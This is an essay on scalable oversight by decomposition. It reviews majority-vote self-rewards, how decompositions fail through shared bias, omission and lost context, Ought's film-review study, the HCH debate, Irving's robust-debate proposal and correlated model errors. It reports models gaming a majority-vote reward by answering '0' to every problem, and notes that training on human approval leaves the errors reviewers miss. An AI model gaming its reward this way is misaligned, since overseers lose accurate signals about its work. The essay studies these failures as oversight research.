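Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 60% of the time and the correct one 40% of the time. The wrong answer has a 68% chance of being the majority among five samples. If training then raises its frequency to 70%, that chance rises to 84%, and at 80% it reaches 94%. The same process helps when the correct answer starts at 60%.

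Zhang and colleagues also mention a cruder shortcut, in which a model answers "0" to every maths problem. All its samples agree, so it earns the full reward. The proposition alone doesn't predict this, since "0" is rarely a model's most common answer at the start of training. But the same parameters produce every answer, and one constant answer may be easier to learn than a separate one for each problem.

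*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from training several small models on 1,024 problems. Using majority voting as the reward produced lasting gains only in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extra training on mathematics, which improved on both maths and science problems. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science problems for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Rewarding a model for its own certainty instead led to collapse in every setting.

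The successful runs also needed an answer key to select the problems. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that each model solved in at least one and at most 15 of 16 attempts. This removed problems that the model always got wrong, where a vote could only reinforce a mistake.

Training before the reinforcement learning stage made a large difference. The standard instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B gained nothing from majority voting. The base model did improve when the researchers first trained it on about 43,500 worked solutions to maths problems that included the full reasoning. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't help. The largest gains came from also training the base model beforehand on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

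Rahman and colleagues connect this to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers, as judged by another language model. On maths problems, the standard Llama model often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't justify them.

Zhang and colleagues report better results for majority voting. It raised the same instruction-tuned Llama model from 47% to 51% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, close to the 51.8% that one method achieved using correct answers. The two studies used different training problems and measured accuracy differently, which may explain some of the conflict. The length of training may explain more. Zhang and colleagues also report that performance under majority voting collapses when training continues, so the result could depend on when the researchers stop.

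Their own alternative compares the steps of the model's reasoning with its conclusion. They stop the reasoning after each step and measure which of several candidate answers is most likely under the model. The reward is high if the model's final answer is already the most likely one after most steps. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this was true of 82% of steps on average in correct responses, compared with 24% in incorrect ones.

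Models trained with this reward did about as well as models trained on correct answers, and the reward stayed accurate for longer than majority voting did. A model could still get a high score for a wrong answer if it reached that answer in the first line and never changed it.

### Rewarding agreement with a decomposition

A reward for decomposition consistency would have some of the same weaknesses. A model that answers "0" to every question would often earn the full reward, because its subanswers would also be "0" and many composition rules would then return "0". The question marks in the 2018 experiments were an early version of this problem. Qwen2.5-3B improved before it collapsed, which suggests that researchers should check accuracy against an answer key throughout training, since a rising reward wouldn't reveal the decline.

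Training on majority votes tends to reinforce the model's first preference, but this problem applies less directly to training on composed answers. A majority vote can only select an answer the model already gives, while a composed answer may be one the model would never reach in a single step, as the Bash labels show. This advantage could disappear if training also adjusted the subanswers to fit the model's first answer.

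It is also unclear how many wrong targets such training could tolerate. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct answers used for reward with the model's own most common wrong answer. In most settings, corrupting up to 30% of the answers did little damage, and Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on maths and science. But the researchers chose the corrupted problems at random. A flawed composition rule gives wrong answers every time on a particular kind of problem, so correct targets on other problems may do less to offset these errors.

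These experiments don't directly test a reward for decomposition consistency. Shin and colleagues train their models to imitate composed answers and don't reward agreement. Self-CTRL rewards agreement, but only between a model's stated rules and its behaviour. Bottman and colleagues, who measured decomposition consistency without training on it, advise against using their score as a standalone training target.

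Composed answers can instead prepare a model for training that rewards correct answers. Shin and colleagues tried this on a task in which a small model applies five operations in a row to a string of letters. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model never produced a correct answer, so it received no reward and learned nothing. They then trained it briefly on 512 composed labels, of which only 77% were correct. This raised its accuracy to 11.5%, enough for reinforcement learning to start working, and further training brought it to 19.2%. The wrong labels mattered less here because the later reward depended on the correct answer, which a program could compute for these strings.

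## Exposing a flawed decomposition with outside evidence

No program can compute the true cost of a future tram line the way one could compute the answers for the strings of letters. A consistency check only compares the model with its decomposer, so we need outside evidence to show that the decomposer is wrong. Which evidence works depends on what is wrong with the decomposer.

### How decompositions go wrong

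Suppose a decomposer has to estimate the total cost of the tram line, whose two stages will really cost 2 and 3 billion. It has a separate worker (a person or a copy of the model) estimate the cost of each stage, then adds the estimates.

An ambiguous subquestion can make the total useless to the city. If one worker gives only the construction cost of the first stage and another adds thirty years of maintenance to the cost of the second, each answer is correct on one reading of "cost", but the total includes maintenance for only one stage.

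The decomposer may also leave something out, such as the depot where the trams park at night. The total can then be too low even if the cost of each stage is accurate.

Context can be lost between workers. The worker on the second stage may have assumed that a single contractor builds both stages, which makes the track cheaper, while the worker on the first stage may have assumed the opposite. If the second worker's reply is just "3 billion", whoever adds the figures can't see the assumption behind it.

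A bias that every worker shares is the hardest fault to notice. If every worker estimates costs 20% too low, the estimates for the stages, 1.6 and 2.4 billion, still add up to the estimate for the total, 4 billion.

### Why a shared bias survives agreement

A model that learned from the same kind of worker also underestimates when asked directly, and answers 4 billion, so the check passes. It still passes if each stage is split into track, stations and wiring, because a sum of numbers that are each 20% too low is itself 20% too low. Multiplying every number by the same factor was one of the false policies that passed checks on sums. Here nobody has to construct such a policy, because copies of one person share that person's habits.

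Asking more workers doesn't help either. Suppose each estimate of the total contains a common bias b and an independent random error with variance σ². The average of n estimates then has a mean squared error of

b² + σ²/n

The second term shrinks as n grows, but b² stays the same. If b is −1 billion and the random errors are typically 2 billion, the average of 100 workers' estimates will usually fall within a few hundred million of 4 billion, which is 1 billion too low.

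In a comment on debate and amplification, Irving warns that a systematic human bias can make the result unsafe even if someone runs the whole tree without these methods' shortcuts. His example is automated safety research, which many organisations plan to oversee with such methods. The bias there is that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

### Ought's film reviews

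In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together judge the whole. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built a case for the claim, whether or not it was true, from subclaims and short quotes. A second expert picked quotes that undermined the case.

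Each judge saw only one step. Some rated how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true, and others rated a subclaim based on its quotes. At least four people rated each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 claims, with about four steps each.

Without any argument, people guessed correctly on 20 of 51 claims, so they couldn't tell true claims from false ones. With the two-level arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Its verdicts were right 69% of the time.

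These numbers depend heavily on two settings that Ought chose after seeing the data. For each step, Ought took almost the lowest rating any judge had given and required it to exceed 23%. When a step instead had to reach 50% at the 25th percentile of its ratings, accuracy fell below 60%. Single-level arguments reached 65% at their own best settings, and Ought could not show that the extra level made a difference.

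Under the 25th-percentile setting, nine false claims got through, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotes, which can't show that something is missing.

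Another false claim described a group of activists in a film as high-school students. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats", meaning to insult adults. Clues to their age were scattered through the review, so no short quote could show the judge all of them. This loss of context also made true claims harder to support, because a reviewer can convey admiration over two paragraphs without stating it in any one sentence.

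The judges in Ought's data also shared a bias: they tended to believe whatever they were asked about. On most steps, their average rating was above 50% even for claims the experts had written to be false, so averaging more judges would have made the method more confident in those claims. Using a very low percentile of the ratings partly corrected for this, but discovering that required knowing the right answers.

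Ought listed many limitations. The employee who wrote each claim also wrote the argument for it and knew the purpose of the experiment. Employees were told to choose claims that suited two-level arguments. Some participants judged several steps of one argument, although Ought tried to prevent this and excluded people who reported it. The results provide little evidence about trees with thousands of steps, but the faults appeared in trees with only four steps.

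### When nobody asks the important question

A more recent experiment shows an omission in a language model's decomposition. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks and pass roughly a fifth of the subtasks to people. They compared the results on 122 questions where the model had low confidence in its answer.

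Splitting raised the share of correct answers to questions about long texts from 37.5% for people working unaided to 62.5%. On 17 items that asked whether an AI system or a person was being deceptive, unaided people got nine right by majority vote and the model alone got 14, but with subtasks the score was zero. The model had split up the surface content of the conversations. Given a chat about gardening, it produced subtasks about gardening advice and none about whether the AI system in the chat was behaving suspiciously. Seventeen items is a small sample, but the explanation is convincing, because answering every gardening question correctly would not have changed the result.

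People may leave considerations out of a decomposition to save effort. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2022) analysed how 806 people chose subgoals while planning routes, and reached the conclusion stated in its title. Saving effort can be sensible when planning a route, but on a question about economic policy, the considerations that take the most effort to think about may be the ones that matter.

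### The comparison with bureaucracies

Critics of HCH, the tree of humans consulting copies of themselves, often compare it to a large organisation. They blame bureaucratic failures on the difficulty of dividing and delegating work. The usual explanation is bad incentives, but copies of one well-meaning person wouldn't have those. In the critics' view, a problem splits cleanly only if the people working on one part need to know little about the others, and such splits are rare and hard to find. Instructions never cover every case, so subordinates have to interpret them. Software teams regularly build the wrong thing even when the customer has explained the whole problem without dividing it up.

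Judging the replies is also hard. Someone who can't tell an expert from a prestigious fraud in some field could delegate the choice, but would then have to judge the delegates, and in a tree of copies each delegate starts with the same ignorance.

Defenders of HCH reply that it doesn't have to be efficient. The person at the top could pass the question unchanged to many teams, which would try different approaches and criticise one another. Over 99% of the work could go into such checks. Workers could receive a link to the question above theirs and ask what it meant. A careful person who couldn't answer might at least say so instead of giving a wrong answer.

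The critics answer that someone still has to know what to check. If the tree fails to ask an important question, a person who doesn't already know the question can't tell from the output that it is missing. Asking the tree for a list of important questions only moves the problem down a level. Defenders concede that their argument is weaker for trained systems than for the ideal tree, since a real training budget might not cover rival teams for every question.

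The defenders' proposals seem to deal with ambiguity and lost context, though they have drawbacks. Rival teams would also catch many omissions, because different people forget different things. HCH avoids office politics by using copies of the same person, but those copies are likely to forget the same things and they all share any bias, so HCH also lacks dissent.

### Questions with known answers

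The most direct test of a decomposer is to try it on questions with known answers. A city could run its cost decomposition on existing tram lines and compare the totals with the final bills. This can expose any of the faults, including a shared bias, because the bills don't depend on what anyone in the tree believes.

If a decomposition fails on 5% of questions, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. But questions with known answers are rarely a random sample of the ones people want to ask. For example, a rule that equates the First Lady with the president's wife gives the right answer for every president since 1945 but the wrong one for James Buchanan, who never married.

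Some questions have no comparable case to check an answer against. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers one such question, whether a new and more capable AI system is safe. Nobody can responsibly test this by putting the system in a position to cause serious harm. Researchers have to test something else, such as its honesty in an artificial setting, and then judge how much evidence the result gives about safety. Physicists believed in the luminiferous aether for decades until experiments and a better theory showed they were wrong. Their error was not dangerous in the meantime, but an error about an AI system's safety could be.

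We can turn known failures into filters, like the one that removed additions with a carry between blocks. A filter adds someone's knowledge of where the rule fails, so it misses any exception that person hasn't thought of. For example, a filter that removes presidents who never married would exclude Buchanan but keep Thomas Jefferson, whose wife died more than eighteen years before he took office. The rule would still name her as First Lady.

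### Checking the leaves against the world

Leaf questions might have known answers even when the parent question does not. For example, a contractor's quotes for rails and concrete would show that the workers' estimates are 20% too low. The check has to compare the estimates with something other than another opinion, because a second optimistic engineer would confirm them.

Correct leaves don't show that the tree is complete, though. If a decomposition left out the depot, the quotes for rails and concrete would still all be accurate. They also reveal little about misunderstandings higher in the tree, such as when a worker adds yearly costs to one-off costs.

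Training a model on human approval makes human spot checks less effective. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the model's remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A reviewer who recognises wrong leaves on sight can fairly easily find ten in a thousand by random sampling, but training on that reviewer's verdicts will already have corrected errors of that kind.

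### Arguments that can lose a few judgements

Irving's 2025 proposal, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong on some small fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. It requires arguments that would hold despite these errors, rather than a way to find them.

In the proposed debate, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may choose a rule for rejecting human answers and replace each rejected answer with whatever he likes, as long as his rule covers at most a fraction ε of questions. If both players have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when some argument for her claim holds up against every such choice.

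In the example of 99 drug studies, 66 of which find the drug effective, Bob can change at most four judgements if ε is 5% and the limit applies evenly across the studies. That leaves at least 62 in favour, which is still a majority.

No one could write down a rule for every possible question, so the post suggests having a copy of Bob, called Cliff, decide whether to reject each answer. The protocol resets Cliff to the same state before every question so that he can't adjust his verdicts along the way, and it samples questions to check that he doesn't reject too many answers. Cliff would have to think out a great deal in advance, and the post leaves open how to avoid this.

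The more serious difficulty is that the human error rate ε depends on which questions people are asked. Suppose people wrongly answer only questions about sarcastic remarks, which make up 1% of the questions they normally meet, so ε is 1%. If trained debaters steer every argument towards sarcastic remarks, nearly all the human answers in the debate could be wrong. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters produce, but they would still be assuming that people answer most of them correctly.

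A reader raised the opposite problem. If the limit applies to all questions people might face, then the questions about one particular tram line are a negligible share. Bob could replace every human answer about that line and stay within his allowance, and Alice could never defend a claim about it. (The reader's own example was whether a given computer program ever halts.)

The same reader asked how anyone would measure ε when the correct answers are unknown. One suggestion in the replies is to have larger and more expert teams re-answer some of the questions. Another is to raise ε until debates stop producing useful results, then lower it slightly. The second method finds a workable value of ε, but that value could be well below people's true error rate. So the proposal protects against a limited number of biased judgements, but not against a bias that affects most of the judgements in an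 argument.

### Two decompositions of one question

A city can also estimate the cost of its tram line in two ways, by stage and by type of spending. Listing spending on track, trains, stations and depots would probably expose the missing depot. A disagreement between the totals wouldn't show which was right, but it would give the city a reason to check them.

Suppose each of two decompositions gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions. If every error has the same cause, both are wrong on the same 20% of questions.

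Most real pairs fall in between. When both have the same error rate ε, and r is the correlation between their errors,

P(both wrong) = ε² + r ε(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.2, this gives 4% for r = 0, 12% for r = 0.5 and 20% for r = 1. For yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always agree, so an agreed answer is 94% likely to be correct if the errors are independent. If the errors share a cause, it is only 80% likely to be correct, the same as an answer from one decomposition.

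A third decomposition widens the difference. If all three agree, the answer is 98.5% likely to be correct when errors are independent, but the likelihood stays at 80% when they have a common cause. Someone who wrongly assumed independence would put the risk of error at 1.5% instead of 20%, even with an accurate error rate for each decomposition. Bowkis and colleagues regard this kind of mistake as a central danger in safety assessments, where studies share methods and assumptions, AI researchers share weights and training data, and human researchers share biases. They think existing methods of oversight by decomposition, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

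Comparing several decompositions is therefore best at revealing mistakes specific to one way of splitting the question. An optimist will tend to underestimate costs whether they split them by stage or by type of spending. Having a different person write each decomposition should help, but only to the extent that those people have different training and worry about different things.

### Subquestions without sight of the parent

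Mistakes can also spread through the wording of the main question. If a user asks, "It was Eleanor Roosevelt, wasn't it?", a model that sees this suggestion while answering the subquestions may choose a president to match it. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested a remedy on a model from the Claude 1.3 generation. The model wrote subquestions, answered each in a separate context without seeing the original question, and then combined the answers.

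The researchers planted biases in the prompts, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, and measured how far accuracy fell.

| Method | Normal accuracy | Loss from a biased prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 11.3 points |
| Subquestions answered in one context | 85.6% | 16.0 points |
| Subquestions answered separately | 81.8% | 3.6 points |

The protection came from answering the subquestions separately, not from splitting the question alone. Answering them separately also made the final answer depend more on the subanswers. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted mistakes into the reasoning, the final answer changed 34% of the time with separate subquestions, compared with 10% for ordinary reasoning. This dependence makes agreement between the direct and decomposed answers more informative, because a model that ignores its subanswers is in effect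 giving its direct answer twice.

Answering subquestions in separate contexts can't remove a mistake that the model makes in every context. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy was 75.3% with separate subquestions, 74.7% when the model saw some examples and answered directly, and 78.7% with ordinary reasoning. These differences are small for a sample of 300 questions, but the results don't suggest that hiding the parent question corrected the misconceptions.

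Isolating workers from the parent question also conflicts with the remedy for lost context. Defenders of HCH want to give workers a link to the parent question so that they can see what a subquestion means, but the link also exposes them to the parent's bias. The four-point drop in normal accuracy is probably one effect of removing it. A decomposer could have some workers answer with the link and others without it. A difference between the two groups' answers would suggest either a bias in the parent or an ambiguity in the subquestion, and a person could check the wording to decide which.

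### Subquestions for a different model

A second model might not share the misconceptions of the first. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how far this is true for four models from different companies: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each answered the same questions once, without seeing the others' work. The errors of repeated samples from one model had a correlation of 0.68. The correlation was 0.52 for models of different sizes from one family and 0.47 for models from different families.

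That reduction was enough to improve accuracy. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the most common answer among the four models was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for the most common answer among 32 samples from one model. On a set of 500 maths problems, all four models agreed on 85%, and 99.5% of those answers were correct.

Unanimity was much weaker evidence of correctness outside mathematics. Unanimous answers were correct 77% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, and 70% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. Some of the mistakes on GPQA occurred because all four models followed the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another. A decomposer that sent these questions to all four models as subquestions would have received the same wrong answer from each.

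Liu calls the rate of unanimous wrong answers the *shared-error floor*, because no threshold for agreement can remove them. The formula for M models is

floor = sᴹ × P(all M are wrong)

where s is the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the particular wrong answer that attracts the others. The second factor depends on the models' average accuracy and on the correlation. For four models that are each wrong 20% of the time, Liu's formula with a correlation of 0.47 gives a 6.4% chance that all are wrong, compared with 0.16% for independent errors. If s is one half, the floor is 0.4%. On a yes-or-no question s is 1, so the floor is the full 6.4%.

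The figures for science need some caution. The GPQA result rests on about 26 unanimous answers, six of which were wrong. The panel's most common answer was correct on only 37% of all GPQA questions, which is low for models of this class, so problems with prompting or grading may have contributed. The paper also has only one author. Its ordering of the correlations is plausible, though, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) also found strongly correlated errors between models from different companies. The correlation between Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini was 0.60 on tasks related to AI oversight, compared with 0.41 between a model and the majority verdict of three people.

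The table applies these correlations to the example of two yes-or-no answers that are each wrong 20% of the time. The studies used different questions and their error rates weren't 20%, so the table illustrates the size of the effect but doesn't predict it for any real pair of answers.

| Source of the two answers | Correlation | Both wrong | Correct when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 4% | 94% |
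| People and a model (Shi and colleagues) | 0.41 | 11% | 87% |
| Models from different families (Liu) | 0.47 | 12% | 86% |
| Sonnet and Gemini (Shi and colleagues) | 0.60 | 14% | 84% |
| One model sampled repeatedly (Liu) | 0.68 | 15% | 83% |
| A single common cause | 1 | 20% | 80% |

Answers from a different model are thus somewhat better evidence than repeated answers from the same model, but they are far from independent. They also test only the questions the model is given. Four models that all follow the First Lady decomposition for Kansas will all answer that there was no First Lady. To test the decomposition itself, each model would have to write its own or answer the parent question directly.

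### Keeping people independent

By these measurements, people's errors are the least correlated, but a decomposition can use people in a way that loses this advantage. Shi and colleagues tested a revision of the subtask method that had missed deception. In the revised version, the model wrote out the overall goal, explained why each subtask mattered, and filled in answers where its confidence was high. People could edit these answers or complete the rest.

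Across 3,957 questions, the majority verdict of three people was correct 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with the subtasks. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong on its own, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The overall gain came from questions that Gemini already got right. On one dataset, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. The comparison wasn't randomised, but a drop of this size suggests that people adopted many of Gemini's mistakes. Their agreement with Gemini became more common and less informative, as agreement among a model's own answers does during distillation.

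Having people answer before they see the model's suggestions would preserve more of their independence, but it would take more work and wouldn't give them knowledge they lack. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier studies in which simple oversight methods had appeared to work. They found that the results were probably due in part to human evaluators knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.
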